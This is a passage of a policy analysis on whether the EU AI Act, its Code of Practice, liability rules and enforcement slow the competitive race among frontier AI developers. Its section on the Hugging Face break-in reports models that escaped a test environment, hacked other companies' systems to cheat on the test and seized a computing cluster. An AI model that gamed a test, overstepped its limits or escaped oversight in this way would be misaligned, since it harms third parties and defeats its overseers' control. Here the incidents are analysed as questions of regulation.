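No company could pay full compensation for an AI catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. At an illustrative €100,000 each, compensation would come to €80 trillion, many times the value of any company. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it a hundred times over than one that would bankrupt it once.

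Gan's model assumes the extreme case, in which a catastrophe destroys everything the developers have at stake. A court would have nothing to take, so the threat of a lawsuit would not change their speed at all. The 33% is therefore what liability could achieve if developers could pay in full. Real liability is better suited to harms that a company would survive, such as a fraud its agent commits or an injury from bad medical advice. It could still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly if the same precautions prevent both small and large failures.

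Legislators can require insurance or set up a compensation fund. Either would make more money available for victims, and insurance would also give developers a reason to be careful beforehand if premiums depended on their conduct. The European Union's Product Liability Directive allows member states to use compensation schemes when the liable company is insolvent. It excludes nuclear damage already covered by international conventions. But insurers can also run out of money, and a fund that pays victims without charging developers for the risk would not slow them down.

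### The case from drugs and aircraft

Competition may be less dangerous than the models suggest. Drug companies race to be first with a new treatment, and Airbus and Boeing compete for the same airline orders. In both industries a lead is worth billions, yet companies rarely compete by skipping safety tests, because regulators will not let them sell a drug or an airliner without evidence that it is safe. Companies still compete, but to be the first to satisfy the regulator. On this view, AI needs ordinary product regulation that is done well, with no limit on the speed of development.

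In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) supports this view by disputing that oversight slows development much, and rejects the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The US Food and Drug Administration used to take a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug. After Congress introduced fees from drug companies and later reforms, the median fell to about 9.9 months, while the number of approvals rose. A British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under supervision shortened the wait for authorisation by 40%. Abiri also cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies, which found that environmental regulation tends to encourage innovation, and argues that predictable steps and deadlines let companies plan.

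Abiri grants that bad rules can cause serious delays and expense. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year. In China, a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE-Bot by about six months, although most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard.

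The drug and finance figures compare one form of regulation with another, not with no regulation, so they show that good oversight is faster than bad oversight but not that oversight slows developers only a little. Even the improved drug review takes almost ten months, and it comes after years of clinical trials. An AI developer may release several models in that time. If Abiri is right that oversight takes little speed from developers, a safety minimum is easier to defend, but it also does less to slow the growth of capabilities and cannot be relied on to restrain the race in that sense.

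Another of Abiri's arguments more directly concerns the reward for being first. On one public ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If leads vanish that quickly, a head start is worth less than developers suppose, and in Gan's model a less valuable head start means a slower race. But this would slow the race only if developers believed a head start was worth less. Even a short lead may be enough to win lasting customers or to get ahead in automating research.

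Drugs and aircraft have features that make control over sales an effective way to regulate them. A drug company earns nothing from a new compound until it can sell it, and the compound does not help its chemists discover the next one, whereas a new AI model can speed up its developer's research as soon as training ends. Much of the danger from a drug or an aircraft also begins when patients or passengers use it, after the regulator has decided whether to allow its sale. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone having sold that company a defective product.

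Tests also reveal more about medicines and aircraft than about AI models. Clinical trials measure a drug's effect on the patients it is meant for, and engineers can load a wing until it breaks.

Finally, these industries survive their failures and learn from them. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival Airbus model, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft around the world, investigators found the causes, and Boeing had to redesign the system involved. Competition can therefore erode safety even in aviation, but the damage was limited and Boeing survived to pay for it. Grey and Segerie point out that an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers, would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Authorities also could not withdraw an AI model once its weights were public.

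## What the EU's systemic-risk rules cover

Drug and aircraft regulators know what each product is for, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act likewise sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. The Council and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single use to sort by. According to the European Parliament's research service, the final Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

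The new chapter joined a law that already combined two traditions, which Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, identify as product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. They warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. A lift's rope either holds the required load or does not, and a lift that passes may be sold throughout the EU. A right such as non-discrimination has no comparable pass-or-fail test, because whether a company has violated it depends on the person and the circumstances. Almada and Petit argued in an earlier version of the article that the Act might deliver too little of both kinds of protection.

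They examine the problem through three themes from research on law and technology. Law tends to lag behind technology (the pacing problem), the way legislators picture a technology affects which problems they notice (the regulatory lens), and new laws inherit the habits of old institutions (path dependence). The regulatory lens matters most for racing, because legislators who picture an AI model as a product will look for dangers in the model rather than in the rivalry between its maker and other companies.

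### Which models the rules select

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they cause or could foreseeably cause harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A danger that much weaker models pose equally is therefore not a systemic risk under the Act, even if it does great harm.

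Under Article 51 of the Act, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured by suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

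Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count covers all operations used to improve the model before deployment, including those for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. This threshold is a hundred times the 10²³ operations that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as the guideline for treating a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose.

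The provider, meaning the company that supplies the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. A developer that plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations may therefore have to notify long before the model is finished, but it can continue training without waiting for permission. Under Article 52, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, and it must publish a list of the models in the class.

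### The duties

Article 53 requires a provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. It must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and Recital 115 says this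 protection should last throughout the model's lifecycle where appropriate.

The reports go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. It has enforced the rules since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The ways a provider can show compliance resemble those for lifts. Once European harmonised standards exist, following them will create a presumption of conformity. Until then, a provider may rely on an approved code of practice. EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated law, under which a provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. But no notified body has to certify the model before it goes on sale.

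### What the Code of Practice asks for

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* turns the four duties into ten commitments, following a logic similar to that of the safety policies some developers had already written for themselves.

A signatory first writes a framework, a document that explains how it assesses and controls systemic risk. The company states when it will run quick tests during a model's life, for instance after a certain amount of training computation. It also describes the safeguards that each level of risk requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and review it at least once a year.

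It then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory under the Code:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise if a model helps people to make or use such weapons, for example by supplying expertise they lack.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
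- Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include major accidents and the concentration of power. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The testers need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company has looked early and found nobody qualified.

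Testers must have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. This is the closest the chapter comes to prescribing a delay, but the teams training the next model can keep working during the tests, as in the example of the two developers with six-month release cycles.

Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something. It may go on to develop, supply or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.

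This is the most promising provision in the Code for slowing the growth of capabilities, because it applies to development as well as sale. It limits risk rather than prescribing effort, so it could also prevent the speeding-up that offsets part of the extra safety work in Gan's model. But each company sets its own limit, judges whether it has reached that limit, and may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". A developer under pressure can therefore choose tiers it expects to satisfy, as long as it can justify them to the AI Office.

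There are two kinds of safeguards. Safety mitigations change what a model does or who can use it, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or giving vetted users access first. Security mitigations prevent theft of the model's weights. They must at least be designed to resist insiders and a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

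The company explains all of this to the AI Office in a model report. The Code requires the report to include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. The company also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. The AI Office might therefore get the full report three weeks after the model's release.

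The remaining commitments cover how the company is organised and how it responds when something goes wrong. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that involves its model, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must also give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these organisational duties, focuses on dividing responsibility between oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. The Code sets no minimum share of computing power for safety, such as the 10% or 25% that Gan tested.

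### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright as well as the one on safety and security.

| What the company signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
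| Safety and security only | xAI |
| None (large developers missing from the list) | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot |

xAI considers the parts on transparency and copyright harmful, and Meta rejected the Code, as Outlook Business (2025) reported. A signature does not mean that a company has a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, providers without such a model may sign the safety chapter voluntarily, and the experts who led the drafting of that chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties.

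The three leading American developers have all signed the EU's code of practice, so the most direct rivals at the frontier work from the same text. Meta and the Chinese companies have not signed. They must still comply with Article 55 for any systemic-risk model they place on the EU market, but they may propose their own way of doing so. Whether the rules work as a safety minimum depends on how strictly the Commission judges those alternatives. If it accepted a weaker one, the company that proposed it would gain the competitive advantage that a safety minimum is meant to remove.

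### Whether competitive pressure counts as a risk

None of these duties mentions competition between developers. Competitive pressure could still fall under the Act's general terms, either as a systemic risk or as a source of one.

Competition between AI developers does not fit the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of models, whereas competition is a relation between companies, including those whose models lack such capabilities. Recital 110 gives a long list of examples, including major accidents, disrupted infrastructure, false content, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists conditions that influence systemic risk, such as misuse, autonomy, access to tools and the provider's strategy for releasing the model. Competition appears in neither list, although the list of conditions ends with "other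 factors".

There is a better case for calling competitive pressure a source of systemic risk. Article 55 covers the sources of systemic risk, including those that arise during development. The Code defines a source as any factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with others. A rushed test programme could meet that definition, and so could the pressure behind it. An appendix to the Code lists 37 potential sources (14 model capabilities, 10 model tendencies and 13 other factors), but rivalry between developers is not among them. The closest entries are conflict between AI models and a model's capability to automate AI research, which could increase the leading developer's speed advantage. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, so the AI Office could argue that competitive pressure is an unlisted source.

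Even if that argument succeeded, it would change little. A provider would have to account for its own haste, perhaps with a wider safety margin or more time for testing. No provision would require it to develop more slowly so that its rivals could do the same, and a company can only mitigate the risks of its own model. As written, the rules do not treat competitive pressure as a systemic risk or list it as a source of one.

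Some of the Code's organisational rules protect safety work from pressure inside a company. The clearest way to satisfy the Code is to assign risk monitoring to a senior executive who is not responsible for research or products. The Code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for the staff who assess the model. These provisions might prevent a manager from cutting a test short because a competitor has announced a release date, but they do not remove the commercial reason for doing so.

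### When a rival's model changes a developer's duties

Several provisions compare a developer or its model with others, and they affect the race in different ways. The most explicit is in the Code's security commitment, which does not require a provider to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, and the provider's other safety duties still apply. But the exemption means that one company can end another's duty to guard a weaker model by publishing a stronger one. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months, so the duty to guard a closed model may last only a short time.

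A company may also do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant tests, except by amounts too small to raise the risk materially. The company must also know the reference model in detail, including its weights if another developer made it. A developer therefore cannot skip outside evaluation merely because a rival has released a similar model with closed weights. Models that advance the frontier still require the full procedure, because the concession is for models that add little capability.

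The Code is less clear about risks that a rival has already created. It suggests that companies study other models on the market when gathering information about a risk. It also describes several of the four compulsory risks in relative terms, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to build weapons. If a competitor's model already gives an attacker the same help, a developer could argue that its own model lowers the barriers only slightly. The Code does not specify whether a company should compare its model with a world without such models or with the models already on the market. Under the second baseline, each release would make the next equally dangerous one easier to justify. Some company policies explicitly allow weaker safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards.

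The Code often requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. When one developer or an academic group invents a better test for dangerous capabilities, other developers may have to adopt one that is as good. The safety minimum can therefore rise without a new law, and a developer that invests in safety methods also raises its competitors' costs. But if the race leaves too few people and too little computing power for safety research, both the state of the art and the legal minimum will improve slowly.

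Other provisions give the AI Office information about the speed of progress. A company must report changes that matter for managing risk, such as a new way to improve capabilities or an architecture that needs much less computation. When companies estimate how soon they will reach a new tier of risk, they may use forecasts made jointly with other providers. The AI Office could learn from these reports that development is accelerating, but the Code does not limit the speed of development in response. The Code also accommodates fast release cycles by letting a company skip its six-monthly report on a leading model if it will place a more capable one on the market within a month.

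### What the compute threshold does

The rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Act sets no upper limit on training compute. A developer that trains one model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and its successor with 2 × 10²⁷ has the same duties for both, although the successor may need more safeguards if it is more dangerous. The threshold could slow a developer only if complying with Article 55 were so expensive that the developer preferred to stay below 10²⁵, which a company trying to lead the field has little reason to do.

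Recent evidence suggests that computation is also a poor measure of how quickly capabilities grow. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for the research that produces them. These operation counts include the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

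Bruegel cited an estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶, under five times as many, yet they are far more capable. Anthropic could have trained most of that year's models as it did even if the EU had banned every training run above 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar pattern across the industry. The best score on the research group's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years before the analysis as in the two years before that. The acceleration came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This shows that new training methods can change the pace of progress. Because the acceleration began in April 2024, more than a year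 before the duties for general-purpose models applied, it is not evidence of whether those duties slow developers down.

Better algorithms also make the threshold less reliable for selecting models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts algorithmic efficiency gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A company could then reproduce today's frontier model without triggering the presumption. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous even after stronger models exist.

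The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried about the opposite error, covering too many models. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Raising it would release large but outdated models from the duties but let more small, efficient models escape the presumption, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single compute threshold can correct both errors, and the experts suggested that the Commission also explore capability-based thresholds.

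The law already classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk, however little computation its training took, but the burden of proof changes at 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, the provider must convince the Commission that its model is an exception. Below it, a provider that does not regard its model as one of the most advanced has no reason to notify the Commission, which would have to discover the model and establish its capabilities itself.

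## Training and internal use before a model is sold

A frontier developer can use a new model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that in early 2026 the best models inside frontier companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones (cited in Pistillo, 2025). During those months, a company's researchers can use the model to build its successor. Most duties in product law begin when a company places a product on the market, which is too late to affect that part of the race.

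### What the AI Act exempts

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems or models that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts all research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a system or model into service or on the market. According to Recital 25, the aim is to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research, and Article 2(8) also covers work on commercial products. Testing in real-world conditions remains subject to the Act, according to the text of the article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

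The EU AI Act covers AI systems once a company sells them or puts them into service, but it covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market. A system is a model together with the parts that make it usable, such as an interface. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, including a company's own use in the EU. The central legal issue is therefore whether a company's own use of its model counts as placing it on the market.

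The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* deals with this in four steps:

- If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply if the company uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
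- The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

A frontier model that staff use only for AI research falls under both of the last two provisions, and they point in opposite directions.

### Duties that begin before release

Some duties start before a model is sold, if the company intends to sell it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. Any later work the developer does on the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle, and the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout.

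The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start even earlier. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate a model's training compute before the pre-training run begins, because they reserve computing power in advance. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before its training starts. But the European Commission describes this duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", and a company that plans to use a model only internally could conclude that it has nothing to notify.

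The Code of Practice's requirement that risks be acceptable also applies during development. The model report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing or evaluating other models. The AI Office would therefore learn whether a model had been used in work on its successor, but only around the time of release, after the internal use has happened.

These early duties are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release from the Act. One possible reading is that once a company sells a model, or is going to, its duties apply to all of the model's development, including work already done. Pistillo accordingly separates the early duties for models that the Act covers from the question of whether it covers internal models at all. On this reading, a developer that abandons a model halfway through training may never have legally been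 its "provider".

### Where lawyers disagree

On the narrow reading, an unreleased model falls outside the rules. Zhang Ying defends this reading in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means first supplying it in the EU. Together, these definitions make the evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties depend on a release. Zhang regards this as a loophole that arose because legislators had a finished, unchanging model in mind.

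Pistillo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A model needs tools, permissions and access to code to be useful inside a company, and these make it part of an AI system. When staff start to use that system, the company has put it into service, and under recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market. Article 2(8) exempts only the work before that point. The narrow reading would also have the odd result that the Act applied to a weak, specialised model inside an internal system but not to the company's most powerful general-purpose model.

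The European Commission has supported parts of the broad reading. Its 2024 question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, excludes models with systemic risk from the exception for internal processes. The 2025 guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Their examples do not include a frontier model that a company uses only for AI research. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

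The scope of the exemption for science in Article 2(6) is also disputed, because the Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats work in controlled conditions and small quantities as scientific, and work in a pilot plant or at full scale as product development. By that standard, training a small model to study how deception arises would be science, while improving the training methods for the next commercial model would not. But research at the Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite its enormous scale, and a general discovery about learning may end up in next year's product. Pistillo therefore offers the comparison only as a starting point.

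The narrow reading has more support in the text for a model used only for AI research. The exclusion for research models is in Article 3(63), while the sentence about systemic-risk models is only in a recital. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it. The broad reading is stronger when the model also maintains the software behind the company's chatbot, because it then helps provide a service to customers.

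Both readings have a geographic limit. The leading developers are American, and a model that only their staff in California use may never enter service in the EU. Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply if the company has staff in the EU who use the system or its output, but a developer could avoid this by restricting those employees' access.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

This dispute became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. IFP, an American think tank, adds that several copies of the models worked together and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Days later, Anthropic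 disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

According to Zhang, safety experts who investigated the OpenAI case found that the company's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. A duty to assess risks during training could have mattered at that point, but only if the Act covered the models.

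According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The break-in happened during a test, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release.

Whether the EU AI Act covered OpenAI's internal test depends largely on which models were involved. Stan names OpenAI's flagship, Sol, as one of the two, while IFP describes the models as unreleased. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, its lifecycle duties would have covered internal tests as well. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a way of gathering data on a system, and OpenAI had not planned the escape, which weakens any argument that the test became real-world testing once the model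 was loose on the internet. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic did inform EU officials, so the complaint may be about who was told first.

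The AI Office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The Commission evidently believes it may ask about such incidents, but no court has yet ruled on whether it can. Even for models that the Act clearly covers, companies may disagree with the Commission about what they must report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes another incident, known as RubyGems, which OpenAI did not formally report, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

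### Using one model to build the next

A company can benefit from a model without selling it. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve made the company's data centres and chip designs more efficient and improved the training of the models it runs on.

IFP reviewed the evidence on such uses in August 2026. In one research project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. It was less clear whether such help was already speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's measurements showed faster progress since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up.

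But the abilities AI research requires are improving quickly. IFP reports that the length of the software tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubles roughly every seven months. In a long-running Anthropic experiment on speeding up the training of an AI model, the company's models now clearly outperform people given the same amount of time. The evidence is less clear for research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. Much of it comes from the companies, and IFP argues that a proper evaluation needs more than their private studies.

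Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and a simple forecasting model from METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. According to IFP, even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, and a shortage of data could hold them back. Until research is fully automated, the work people still do limits how much it speeds up. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people took as long as before on the other half, research would go only twice as fast, and the slowest part of the work would increasingly set the pace.

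Even a moderate speed-up in research changes the effect of delaying a model's sale. If a regulator holds up a release for two months, the developer loses two months of sales but can go on using the model for research. It could even use some of the computing power that would have served customers for research. The speed-up also makes a lead more valuable. A rival following the same path one month behind stays one month behind, but if each month brings twice as much progress, the gap in capability is twice as wide.

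Developers still have good reasons to sell their best models, since they need revenue to pay for chips and would otherwise leave the market to their rivals. These pressures may explain why the average gap between internal and public models was only about two months. But if AI takes over more of the research, the benefit of using a model internally will grow, and strict rules on release would give developers another reason to delay it.

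### Three models, one sale

An invented example shows which duties apply at each stage. An American developer with some research staff in Ireland trains three models, A, B and C, each in its own pre-training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. Staff in both countries use A to write the training code for B, and B to run experiments and generate data for C. The developer sells only C. The table follows the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins with its pre-training run.

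| Step | Duties if only outside supply counts | Duties if internal use also counts |
|---|---|---|
| January to April: trains A | None | Notify the Commission about A; assess and mitigate its risks |
| May to August: uses A to train B | None | All systemic-risk duties for A; notification and risk assessment for B |
| September to December: uses B to train C | Notification and risk assessment for C; none for A or B | The same for C; all systemic-risk duties for A and B |
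| January: tests C and begins to use it for research | Continued risk assessment for C | All systemic-risk duties for C |
| February: sells C in the EU | All duties for C, including the model report | All duties for C continue |

If only supply outside the company counts, the Commission first hears from the developer roughly eight months after the work began and receives the full report on C after thirteen months. It never receives a report on A or B. If A broke into another company's systems in June, the developer would have no duty under the Act to tell the AI Office.

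The outcome changes if the developer makes all three models from a single pre-training run and improves them only through later training. The Commission treats versions from one pre-training run as the same model, so A and B would be earlier stages of C. The duties for C would then cover the whole period, including the months when staff used A and B. Two companies that do almost the same research can therefore have very different duties, depending on whether they start a new pre-training run.

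If the developer had no staff in Ireland and none of the models' output reached the EU before February, the duties in the middle column would probably apply on either reading. California, by contrast, requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

Even the duties in the right-hand column would not limit how much A speeds up work on B. Only a limit on using AI for AI research would do that directly. The developer would have to test A, secure it, report serious incidents, and stop using it if it judged the risks unacceptable. But if A passed, the developer could run as many copies as its computers could handle and start training B the same day.

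## Enforcement and what a penalty costs a leading developer

Whether the EU's rules deter a developer from skimping on safety tests depends on how likely the AI Office is to discover a breach and what the breach then costs. The Office gained its formal powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Providers of models that went on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, but those models are no longer at the frontier.

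### From questions to fines

The AI Office prefers to start informally, with "technical compliance dialogues". If these don't settle its concerns, it can use four formal powers of increasing severity.

The mildest enforcement measure is a request for information, which the European Commission's *Article 91* page describes. The Commission can demand the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

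Under Article 92 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office may next evaluate the model itself if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, its advisory body of independent experts. The Office can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. This lets it check a company's test results independently. But an evaluation does not by itself stop sales, so a developer loses no time to its rivals while the evaluators work.

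The Commission can then request measures from the provider. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it.

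The first item does not cover Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could therefore make a developer repeat a rushed test only by evaluating the model and finding serious concern, acting against its sale, or fining the company for the breach. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission may make them binding in return for closing the matter. These could include longer testing, but they would bind only the company that made them. None of the three measures limits how fast a company trains its next model.

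Fines are the last step in enforcement. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses to provide information or access to a model, or fails to comply with a measure the Commission has requested. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every breach. The 3% maximum is lower than those under the EU's Digital Services Act (6%) and its data protection law (4%).

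### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

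Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

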